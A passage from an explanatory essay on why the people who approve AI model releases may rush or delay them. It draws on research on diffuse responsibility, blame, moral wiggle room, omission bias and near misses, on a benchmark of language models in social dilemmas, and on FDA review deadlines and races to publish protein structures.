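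Meta replied that humans, not AI, still make the risk decisions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That does not address Krieger's point about those humans' incentives. But launch speed is only one of Meta's measures, and its effect would be small if it counted for little in pay and promotion. AI ethics staff have also described pressure from launch targets.

### The problem of many hands

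When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that we should still hold officials personally responsible, according to what each caused and whether they could have acted otherwise.

Suppose the office assistant leads to a wave of fraud. The tester can say she had two weeks and covered what she could. The product manager set the date before anyone knew about the scam messages. The advisers relied on the tests, and the executive relied on the advisers. Responsibility for the harm is spread across all of them, but everyone knows who asked for the six-week delay, so each of them has less to fear from approving the release than from objecting to it.

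The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where several people's actions together produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The office assistant case is closer to fragmented responsibility, since the manager can answer for the deadline and the tester for a gap in the tests. A company could still judge each of them on their own part if it kept records of who decided what.

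Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, considers the common excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If this excuses one person, it also excuses each possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible. A gatekeeper may be right that a rival's model would have caused the same fraud, and that affects how much harm holding back her company's model would prevent. But she is still responsible for approving her own company's model.

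Thompson also holds an executive responsible for a failure she did not specifically foresee if she should have known that failures of that kind were likely, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. By this standard, an executive who rewards early launches is partly responsible for the faults that hurried testers miss.

Even so, he accepts that the damage an organisation does can be far greater than all the individual faults behind it. Sanctions that fit each person's fault may then be small compared with the harm. Sometimes investigators don't try to assign fault at all. The commission on the September 11 attacks chose not to blame individuals, and one of its chairs later said a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart.

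Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance and holding them responsible for fixing the organisation's structure. He says they should be independent and know the organisation well, but notes that these aims conflict, since people often learn the most from colleagues they depend on. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the same difficulty because the leaders it advises also appoint its members.

Thompson mainly asks who ought to answer for harm, and his cases don't measure how often people escape blame. A company can also reduce the problem by naming one person who decides, as OpenAI does, because that person would find it harder to avoid blame by pointing to the many others involved.

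### When a scandal is the greater threat

A harmful release is an act, and experiments suggest that people often blame harmful acts more than equally harmful failures to act. A scandal could also end an executive's career, while a late launch usually doesn't. If the people who approve releases fear blame and career damage enough, they will hold back too many models.

In the office assistant example, the six-week hold lowers the chance of a wave of fraud from 2% to 0.5%. Suppose the delay costs the gatekeeper a $50,000 bonus. If every such wave would be traced to her, she gains by holding only when the scandal would do her harm equivalent to more than about $3.3 million, counting lost pay, reputation and peace of mind. A senior executive could lose that much. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone would connect the fraud with her while she still had a career to lose, the threshold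 rises to about $33 million, which few people could lose.

The incentives of a person who approves AI releases can push her toward release or delay. The direction depends heavily on whether others can trace harm to her, and how soon. It also depends on what she personally loses from a delay. Drug regulators don't lose a bonus when a company misses its sales forecast, and the mistake people notice is approving a harmful drug. Someone with similar incentives who approves AI releases has reason to hold back even a model whose benefits outweigh its risks.

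The law could make scandals more costly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, pointed to civil and criminal liability for rogue AI agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. But a fine on the company makes the company bear more of the harm, and affects the gatekeeper only if she is personally liable or the company penalizes her through her pay or position.

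Some companies hire people specifically to be cautious. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to reduce harms from its technology, at $555,000 a year plus equity. A disaster would reflect badly on the person in that job, while a late launch might show that she was doing her job. This could make her too cautious. The equity partly offsets this because it ties her wealth to the company's revenue as well as its legal losses. It doesn't give her a stake in harm that the company never pays for.

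OpenAI's treatment of its safety staff is in dispute. In October 2026, it said it had dismissed three safety researchers for breaking rules on sensitive information. The three accused it of putting corporate interests before safety and feared that its handling of the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The dispute was not about a release decision, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats the people who approve releases. Forgiveness could also make them more willing either to delay a release needlessly or to approve a harmful one, since it reduces the consequences they face for both mistakes.

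A cautious employee changes the outcome only if she can stop a release or persuade someone who can. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next", according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express. OpenAI responded that it holds models back when necessary.

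## Experiments on certain losses and uncertain, spread-out harm

Bonuses and blame can push a gatekeeper toward an early release even if she weighs the harm correctly. Experiments can help show whether she would weigh it correctly. The clearest test would make one person bear both the loss from delay and the harm from release. Most researchers have instead offered people money and let the harm fall on others, so their results mix misjudgement with selfishness. The results still show which features of a harm make people more willing to cause it.

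### Harm spread over many people

*Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2016) describes a game that closely resembles a decision about diffuse harm. One person, the decider, chooses how many units of a good to provide. In one version, each unit earns 1 for the decider and 1 for a poorer participant, and costs each member of a group of payers 1. With 32 payers, deciders provided 5.6 units on average, so the two beneficiaries gained a total of 11.2 while the payers lost a total of 179.2.

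Deciders provided less when there were four payers instead of one, but on average they made the same choice for 4, 8, 16 and 32 payers. Schumacher and colleagues estimate that about 65% of people care about the payers but ignore how many there are.

Selfishness doesn't explain this. *Us and Them* (Kesternich, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2013) reports an earlier version with 383 Munich students. In one of the games in which deciders earned nothing for providing the good, they provided about 3.4 units whether three, six or forty people paid. With forty payers, the receiver gained 3.4 tokens and the group as a whole lost 132.6, at 50 cents a token. If forty people together count for no more than three, each of the forty gets less than a tenth of the weight that each of the three gets. In the earlier release formula, w would then fall as the number of victims grew.

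Kesternich and colleagues also kept the total cost fixed and changed only how many people shared it. When six people paid instead of one, deciders provided about 27% more. This increase was statistically significant only among participants who had shown concern for the worst-off person in other games, although spreading the cost even more widely affected everybody. Providing more can be defended, since six small losses may hurt less than one large one. So a gatekeeper who worries less about $10 billion of fraud because each victim loses only $500 isn't necessarily making a mistake. That defence doesn't apply if she would be no more worried about 20 million victims losing $500 each than about 2 million losing $500 each.

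People will also take more from a crowd than from one person when they gain more by doing so. *Selfish to the Masses* describes an experiment with 640 participants, half of whom could each take up to half the earnings of 16 others, for a maximum gain of about €100. More than half took the maximum, and almost nobody declined to take anything. Yet the same people shared money with a single stranger in a standard €10 game. They could gain about ten times as much from the group, so the size of the gain may explain much of the difference.

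A gatekeeper who is insensitive to numbers could also hold a model back for too long, because she may give the many users waiting for it as little weight as she gives fraud victims. She is less likely to overlook the company's own loss.

Nordgren and McDonnell's "scope-severity paradox" is the stronger claim that people judge a harm less severe when it has more victims. They asked 60 people about a financial adviser who had defrauded either 3 clients or 30. According to Cognition and Culture's *The scope-severity paradox*, participants thought the crime less serious when there were 30 victims, and described a typical victim in less detail. In another experiment, participants imagined working for a company that had sold tainted food. Kellogg School of Management's *The ‘scope-severity paradox’* (2010) reports that they were less inclined to blow the whistle when more people had fallen ill.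 Participants recommended a harsher penalty when they were given a victim's photograph, name and occupation. When victims were identified this way, the penalty no longer fell as their number rose, but it didn't rise either.

Nordgren and McDonnell also examined more than 130 American verdicts on asbestos, lead paint and toxic mould, and found lower damages in cases with more victims. Kellogg School of Management describes these as total damages and Cognition and Culture as punitive damages, a narrower category meant to punish. The science writer Ben Goldacre, in a Guardian column carried in TUC's *Multiple killers face lower penalties*, noted that companies that harm many people may be larger, with better lawyers and "deniable lines of responsibility", which could also explain the lower damages.

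Rottman and Young (2019), by contrast, found that people judged large doses of harm clearly more wrong than small ones. The paradox therefore doesn't hold for harm in general, and an experiment with 60 participants is weak evidence that gatekeepers will mind a harm less as it grows. There is better evidence that concern stops growing after the first few victims.

### Victims without faces

At the time of a release decision, nobody knows who the victims of a future fraud will be. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, tested whether this kind of uncertainty affects giving, without telling participants anything personal about the victims. In a laboratory game, participants gave more to people who lost money if the losers had already been drawn at random than if they were about to be drawn. In a field study, people gave more toward a house for a needy family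 if the charity had already chosen the family from a list, even though donors in both groups knew equally little about who would benefit.

This is one form of the identifiable-victim effect, the idea that people care more about a particular victim than about a statistical one. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports a better-known experiment, in which participants gave an average of $2.38 when they saw an African girl's name and face and $1.14 when they read statistics about hunger instead.

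The effect has not held up well. Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (2016), pooled 41 studies and found a correlation of only about 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people gave. When Maier, Wong and Feldman corrected these data for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average fell to 0.002. They also repeated the 2007 experiment and found no effect, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications. In another well-known experiment, people had given most to a single identified victim. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated it with 2,003 participants and also failed to replicate the result.

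Neither replication tested the 2003 comparison between victims already chosen and victims not yet chosen. But if a name and a photograph make no measurable difference, whether chance has already picked the victim is unlikely to matter much. A gatekeeper may well neglect the number of people a release could harm, but there is little reason to think she would give them more weight if she knew their names.

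### Uncertainty as an excuse

Dana, Weber and Kuang (*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, 2007) had people choose between two ways of splitting money between themselves and a stranger. In the ordinary version, option A paid the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, while option B paid each of them $5. About three-quarters chose B.

In another version, choosers knew their own payments but not the stranger's. Either the payments were the same as before, or the stranger's two payments were swapped, so that A was better for both people.

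| | Chooser receives | Stranger receives if interests conflict | Stranger receives if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Choosers could click a button for free to find out which case applied, but about 44% didn't. When interests conflicted, about 38% of choosers took the fair option, half the share in the ordinary version. Many people who would be fair if they knew the facts apparently preferred not to learn them.

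The experiment was small, with 32 choosers in the hidden version, but later studies have found the same pattern. A meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), found that about 40% of people avoid free information about how their choice affects others, and that this makes them roughly 16 percentage points less generous. Some of them seem to be inattentive or to dislike the effort rather than to be seeking an excuse. A gatekeeper could similarly avoid commissioning a test that might force her to delay.

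People can also use a risk they already know about as an excuse for selfishness. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016), the economist Christine Exley had participants value risky payments to themselves and to a charity. They treated both risks similarly when their own money and the charity's did not compete. When they had to choose between keeping money and giving it, they became more averse to risk in the charity's payment and less averse to risk in their own. Risk aversion alone would not produce this difference. Garcia, Massoni and Villeval later found similar excuses in donation choices where participants didn't know the exact odds.

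Uncertainty can also make people less selfish. In *Uncertainty about the impact of social decisions increases prosocial behaviour*, Kappes and colleagues (2018) distinguished uncertainty about whether a bad outcome will happen from uncertainty about how badly it would hurt the people affected. A worker with flu, for example, may doubt that she will infect a colleague, and may also not know whether that colleague would be in bed for two days or end up in hospital. Doubt about whether harm would happen made people more selfish, as in earlier work, but doubt about how badly others would suffer made them more considerate, both in games for real money and in hypothetical decisions about infectious disease.

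The office-assistant example involves both kinds of doubt. With only a 1-in-50 chance of a wave of fraud, a gatekeeper can easily think that nothing will happen. A gatekeeper who wonders whether some victims would lose their rent money may become more careful. So the effect of a safety report could depend on its wording, since a report that gives only a probability leaves out the uncertainty about how badly victims would be hurt, which seems to make people cautious.

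### "If I don't, someone else will"

In Falk and Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), participants in Bonn could take €10 or save the life of a healthy laboratory mouse. The mice were surplus to research and would otherwise have been killed. When people decided alone, 46% took the money. In the market versions, buyers and sellers bargained over a price, and the mouse died if they made a deal. There, 72% of sellers agreed to €10 or less when one seller faced one buyer, and 76% did in a larger market.

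Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023) reproduced the main difference between people in a market and people deciding alone. However, the people in the market had made repeated decisions, while those deciding alone had made only one. After adding comparison groups, the researchers found that repetition, not market interaction, explained the decline in moral values. AI companies also make the same kind of decision repeatedly, so they may be prone to a similar decline.

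The broadest test of how competition affects moral behaviour is Huber, Dreber and colleagues' *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023), which randomly assigned 18,123 people to 45 experiments designed by different research teams. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, but the effect varied widely between designs. A single experiment therefore can't show how strongly competition affects a gatekeeper's moral choices.

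Competition also gives people the excuse that refusing would change nothing. Falk, Neuber and Szech studied this excuse in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). In one condition, each participant chose alone whether to take money and let one mouse die. In another, eight people chose at the same time, and all eight mice died if even one person took the money. A significantly larger share took the money in the group, and a second experiment with charitable donations produced the same pattern. People's beliefs about whether their own choice would matter explained much of the difference.

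Taking the money in the group can be rational. Suppose that each of the other seven people has a 46% chance of taking it, as in the individual choices in *Morals and Markets*. The chance that all seven refuse is then about 1.3%, and the eighth person's refusal saves mice only if they all do. On average, that refusal saves about a tenth of a mouse, whereas refusing in the individual choice would have saved a whole one. The same calculation appears in the economic argument about what a rival would release anyway. But if everyone in the group reasons this way, the mice are almost certain to die.

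Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, studied when people use the excuse that someone else will make a selfish choice if they don't. They compared situations where a selfish option would disappear if the participant refused it with situations where somebody else could take it instead. Participants were more likely to take the option when somebody else could if no clear social norm condemned doing so, but this made no difference where such a norm existed.

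In release decisions, the excuse should then be weakest for plainly unacceptable acts, such as releasing a model known to give working instructions for a biological weapon, and strongest where the industry has no agreed standard. The industry probably has no agreed standard for deciding, for example, whether an AI office assistant needs six more weeks of work on scam messages.

### Luck that looks like safety

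A near miss is an event that could have ended badly but didn't. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants, including NASA staff, judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and better than the one whose mission failed.

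Near misses also affected what people did next. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) describes a simulation in which teams steered a rover across Mars. The forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, and a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half the teams learned that the rover had driven through storms before without damage. Three-quarters of these teams drove on, compared with 13% of the teams that knew nothing about earlier storms.

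Three safe crossings are some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the risk is lower than engineers think. A rover would get through three storms unharmed about 22% of the time if the chance of damage in each storm were 40%, and about 73% of the time if it were 10%. The record of past AI releases is harder to interpret, because they may have caused harm that nobody has traced to them.

In later work on hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people took more precautions when a near miss was clearly almost a disaster, and fewer when it seemed to show that they were safe. How a company describes a near miss in its own records could therefore affect its next decision. The best-known real example is NASA's shuttle flights that survived damage.

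### The blame for acting

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an act more severely than equal harm from a failure to act. It should favour holding back a model. In a scenario from Spranca, Minsk and Baron's *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991), a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. He either recommends a dish the opponent is allergic to or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Many participants judged the recommendation worse, although the intention and the result were the same.

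Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) replicated this finding with 313 people. Those who read about the harmful act judged it more immoral than the others judged the omission. The difference was just under half a standard deviation, which is moderate for a psychology experiment. Participants also thought the player who spoke had caused the harm more directly and had intended it more.

Releasing a model is an act, and users who miss its benefits suffer from an omission. But harm from misuse is usually a side effect that the company doesn't want, and people are more lenient about side effects. In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online. Both groups judged harm less wrong when it was a by-product of an action than when it was done directly. This suggests that people would be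 less inclined to delay a release because strangers might use the model for fraud than because the model itself might delete a customer's files.

The direction of omission bias may also depend on the company's routine. If a model will be released on 1 March unless somebody objects, the gatekeeper has to act to stop it, and letting the release go ahead feels more like doing nothing. The experiments on omission bias didn't test release schedules, but this suggests that a company could make the bias favor caution by requiring explicit approval before each launch.

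### Games with a shared disaster

Laboratory games about climate change resemble a race in which everybody loses if disaster occurs. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, had players contribute money to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. When players knew where the threshold was, groups almost always avoided disaster. When they knew only the range in which it lay, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about how large the loss would be made little difference. AI companies are more like the players who knew only the range, because nobody knows how much testing is enough. But the players were paying for prevention, and none of them gained by finishing first.

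Another such game involved people acting for others. Groups had to reach a joint target or lose their remaining money, and in one version each of the six players represented two other people as well as themselves. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports that these representatives were more likely to contribute less than their fair share than players acting only for themselves, with 15 groups in each version. Across the game's versions, players who gave less than their fair share ended up with more money. A chief executive who acts for shareholders may have a similar reason to let rivals make the sacrifices that caution requires.

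In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on dilemmas of this kind. They had GPT-5.1 turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios on topics including military escalation, medical malpractice and races to build more capable systems. Each scenario gives two players the same pair of options and describes who gains and loses. Both players were usually copies of the same model. The models reached the outcome with the highest combined benefit 61% of the time.

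The models did worse in scenarios built like a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. On average, they chose restraint in 47% of these scenarios, but Claude 4.5 Opus chose it 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. The average was 77% in games of chicken, where the worst outcome comes if neither side gives way. Cobben and colleagues don't report decisions about releasing AI models separately, so these figures don't measure how often the models chose a safe release.

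Changing the presentation or the rules had large effects:

- Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of socially best choices by 10.6 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken scenarios. With only the numbers and no story, the models made the self-interested choice in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.
- A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each player raised the share of socially best outcomes by 31 points in a test with six models.
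- Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points overall. They backfired in chicken, where mutual crashes rose from 6% to 38%, because models that expected the other side to swerve often went straight ahead.

These results describe language models and are not evidence about executives. They matter more directly if companies ask models for advice about a launch, because a prompt with a table of profits and losses might produce more competitive advice than one that describes the same decision in words.

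### From students to release committees

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers who could gain a few dollars or euros. A gatekeeper has experience, expert advisers and far more at stake. Experience alone may not keep her from making the same mistakes, since Dillon and Tinsley's participants included people who worked on space missions. Larger stakes could make her more careful, but they also increase the reward for ignoring harm, as the large prize did in the robbery game.

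A gatekeeper is also less anonymous than the players, because she signs her decisions and journalists may later ask about them. *Reputational concerns, not altruism, motivate restraint when gambling with other people's money* describes a study by Bereczkei and colleagues in which students could volunteer for charity. The share who volunteered rose from 25% to 50% when classmates could see who did. Being identifiable should make a gatekeeper more considerate than anonymous players, though mainly about harm that others can trace.

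Gatekeepers don't receive the company's profit directly, so the experiments in which people enriched themselves may exaggerate the temptation. The group-size games in *One, Two, Many* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2017) are more informative, because deciders imposed large, dispersed costs whether or not they themselves gained. A gatekeeper who wants to help her colleagues or users could likewise neglect the number of victims.

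Having several people decide is not a reliable remedy. In another version of the game by Dana, Weber and Kuang, two choosers decided together, and either could guarantee the fair result for everyone by choosing it. About 65% chose the selfish option, compared with 26% of people deciding alone. Each could hope that the other would be fair. A safety committee in which any member can block a release might have the same problem, although its members, unlike the choosers, can talk to each other first.

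None of these results gives a value of w for a real release. The games had at most 40 payers, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for 20 million. The results do cast doubt on one simple remedy, showing the decision-maker the total harm. Kesternich and colleagues displayed the whole group's payoff on the screen where participants made each choice, and on average participants still gave 40 people no more weight than three.

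## Drug reviewers, structural biologists and NASA managers under time pressure

Scientists decide when to publish, drug regulators decide what to approve, and NASA managers decided whether to launch the space shuttle. Their choices resemble an AI release decision more closely than a laboratory game does, because the downside of waiting was known and the downside of going ahead was uncertain. They also left records of their decisions and the outcomes.

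### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and drug designers use those shapes to find molecules that fit the proteins. A biologist grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them and builds a model of the atoms from the resulting pattern. She can usually improve the model by growing better crystals or refining it for longer. But the first team to publish gets more of the credit, and she rarely knows how close her rivals are.

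In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether competition makes scientists hurry. Their model extends earlier models of scientific races by letting scientists choose which projects to enter. Important proteins attract more teams, so the model predicts that scientists will rush their most important work the most.

The test relies on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that itself calculates or checks the quality of each structure, so scientists can't exaggerate it. Hill and Stein combined three measures of quality: how fine the detail is, how well the model fits data set aside for checking, and how many of its angles are physically implausible. They measured time spent as the interval between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the finished structure.

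Rivalry is harder to measure, because scientists react to the rivals they fear, but the archive records only those who turn up. Hill and Stein therefore relied mainly on a protein's importance. They used facts known before the work began, such as the species and the number of papers already written about the protein, to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a recorded race than those at the 10th.

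Important proteins could also be harder to solve, which would lower the quality of their structures even if nobody rushed. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups have less to gain from being first and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures.

| Important proteins compared with less important ones | University and company laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
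|---|---|---|
| Time spent | About 2.5 months less | Nearly 2 months more |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.7 lower | 0.3 lower |

If important proteins are equally hard for both groups, competition explains the difference between the columns, about four months and 0.4 standard deviations. The genomics groups may also care somewhat about priority, and if so, the true effect on quality is larger. Differences between researchers don't explain the pattern, because the same laboratory heads produced lower-quality structures when they worked on more important proteins.

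The results for races that the archive did record fit less well. Scientists in those races finished about five months sooner, but their structures were of almost the same quality as others'. Hill and Stein point out that recorded races are a poor measure of the rivalry scientists expect, which would make any effect look smaller than it is. But that should weaken the effects on both speed and quality, and only the effect on quality disappeared. Perhaps the strongest laboratories, which do good work even in a hurry, are more likely to be in races.

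Hill and Stein also used human proteins, which attract more teams because of their medical uses, as a stand-in for competition. The extra competition was associated with work that was about two months faster and 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. This comparison is valid only if human proteins aren't inherently harder to solve than others, and measures of their size and complexity suggest that they aren't.

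A survey experiment avoids these problems by assigning the rivalry at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project on which a rival was either very likely or very unlikely to be working. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. The first group's combined score for planned quality checks was only about 3% lower, although the drop was 5% to 10% for repeating the main experiments and running additional ones. Researchers in other sciences gave broadly similar answers. The projects were imaginary, and about nine in ten of the scientists contacted did not complete the survey, but the results support a large effect on speed and a smaller one on care.

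Other teams later solved the same proteins again, which closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality. The first improvement took an average of 3.1 years. A better structure usually requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000, so Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. They don't subtract the value of having a rough structure sooner, though a rough structure may be enough for a biologist who only wants to know what a protein does.

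In both structural biology and AI, competitors can't see each other's progress, and other people bear much of the burden when something goes wrong. But a poor protein structure endangers nobody directly, and anyone can look up its quality. Structural biologists hurried even though their work would be graded publicly, so publishing test scores for AI models may not be enough to stop companies from hurrying.

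The field once had a custom that prevented such races. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams generally let that team finish. The custom broke down as the field grew and the number of unsolved proteins fell, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has deadlines to meet, even though it has no competitors. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency accepted targets for how long reviews would take. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law requires the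 agency to meet the deadlines, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, so the agency has good reason not to miss many.

Anyone could now count late decisions, but a drug's unknown side effects were still as hard to see as before. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. It then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

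| Later problem | Odds for deadline approvals, as a multiple of the odds for other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The maker stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If companies withdrew 2% of other drugs for safety reasons, odds 5.5 times as high would mean they withdrew about 10% of the deadline drugs. But withdrawals are rare, and the intervals are so wide that the true effect could be slight or very large.

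FDA staff, including the economist Clark Nardinelli and the senior official Robert Temple, challenged the study's data in a letter to the same journal. Their own analysis found no significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Carpenter and his colleagues reanalysed the data and stood by their conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which Carpenter published with three other co-authors in 2012, again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems.

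Even a reliable link would not prove that the deadlines caused the problems. Reviewers can approve an excellent drug early, while a doubtful one is likely to take all the time available, and doubtful drugs could have more safety problems with or without a deadline. The FDA can also meet a deadline without approving the drug, by rejecting the application or asking for more data. Still, Carpenter's 2012 study of records from the agency's outside advisory committees found some evidence that deadlines cut short discussion late in the review, which could do harm.

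Faster reviews may have been worthwhile anyway. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that earlier access to drugs under the fee system saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at 56,000 years, as an extreme upper limit. So deadlines can do more good than harm even if they lead reviewers to approve some drugs they should have held. A launch date at an AI company could have the same mixed effect.

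As with these deadlines, bosses can see at once whether staff have met a planned launch date. But an FDA reviewer earns nothing from a drug's sales. If a deadline affects even her decisions, it could have at least as much effect on a gatekeeper whose company makes money from the launch. An AI company can switch off a harmful model that runs on its own computers, much as a drug company can stop selling a harmful drug, but it can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

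Harm from a drug can also be hard to trace. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a clinical trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A doctor treating one of these patients could not have told whether the drug was the cause, because so many people have heart attacks without taking it. Fraud committed with the help of a language model can be just as hard to trace, and nobody runs an equivalent of the trials in which drug makers compare patients who take a drug with patients who don't.

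### When the regulator is blamed for approving

Critics accuse the FDA of too much caution more often than too little. If it approves a drug that kills people, newspapers print the victims' names, Congress holds hearings and officials have to explain themselves. People who die because the FDA delayed a drug die of the disease they already had, and their families may never hear of the drug. An FDA reviewer without a deadline therefore has the opposite incentives to the gatekeeper in the earlier blame table, who was blamed for lateness and seldom for harm.

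The agency's best-known success fits this account. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, and kept asking its American distributor for more evidence that it was safe. Doctors then discovered that it had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies abroad, and in 1962 President Kennedy gave her a medal. She got credit for her caution because other countries had released the drug and the damage was unmistakable. If every country had waited, she might have been remembered, if at all, for delaying the approval of a sedative.

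Henry Miller, a former FDA official and a critic of the agency, describes the same incentive. In 1982, his team was ready to recommend approval of genetically engineered human insulin after only a few months. Miller recalls that his supervisor hesitated because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The FDA still approved the insulin that year.

Patients waiting for drugs can also make themselves visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and over the next few years the agency created quicker routes to approval for drugs against life-threatening diseases. Carpenter (2002), in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval*, found that the agency acted faster on drugs for diseases with more press coverage and wealthier patient organisations.

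The FDA differs from an AI company in which mistakes attract attention, and it doesn't collect the revenue from an approval. Comparing them therefore can't show which difference makes the FDA cautious and the company quick. Comparisons within the FDA are more useful because its reviewers never receive that revenue. Reviewers appear to have moved faster when deadlines exposed delay and when patients drew attention to it. Diseases with more press coverage may also be more urgent in ways the statistics missed, but the evidence suggests that gatekeepers guard against whichever mistake other people can see.

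### How strict approval should be

A reviewer who fears blame could still set the right standard by accident. Checking this requires comparing the harm from approving a bad drug with the harm from rejecting a good one. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) makes this comparison using American data on the burden each disease places on patients.

Before approval, a company normally has to show in a clinical trial that its drug works. By convention, the trial must be strict enough that a useless drug would pass only 2.5% of the time. Making the test stricter lets fewer useless drugs through, but it also rejects more effective ones. The best standard has the lowest expected cost:

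chance the drug is useless × chance it passes anyway × cost of approving it
\+ chance the drug works × chance it fails anyway × cost of rejecting it

A simplified example shows how much the answer depends on these costs. Suppose that half of all drugs work, that the trial is large enough to pass 90% of the effective ones at the usual 2.5% standard, and that the random error in the result follows a bell curve. The best standards are then as follows.

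| Which mistake costs more | Useless drugs that should pass | Effective drugs that fail as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an effective drug costs ten times as much | 18% | 1% |
| Both cost the same | 5% | 5% |
| Approving a useless drug costs ten times as much | 1% | 18% |

In this example, the usual 2.5% standard is right only if approving a useless drug does about three times as much harm as rejecting an effective one. A regulator who applies the standard to every disease acts as though that ratio were the same for all of them.

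Pancreatic cancer kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, so apart from side effects, a patient loses little by trying a drug that turns out not to work. Isakov and colleagues calculate that the best approval standard for pancreatic cancer drugs would let 23.9% to 27.8% of useless drugs pass. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the figure is 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard is slightly too lenient for that disease. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Clinical trial study design* (2017), Lo adds that easier approval for the worst diseases would encourage companies to develop more treatments for them.

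The results don't show that fear of blame produced the 2.5% standard, or that the FDA always follows it. The agency already accepts weaker evidence for some drugs against serious diseases. The calculation also depends on how one values a year of illness against a side effect. Still, a gatekeeper could use the same method for AI models. A model that helps doctors with untreatable diseases might deserve release on weaker evidence of safety than a slightly better office assistant. But the gatekeeper would have much less data, because regulators have statistics on every major disease and she has no comparable statistics on harm from AI.

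### Challenger

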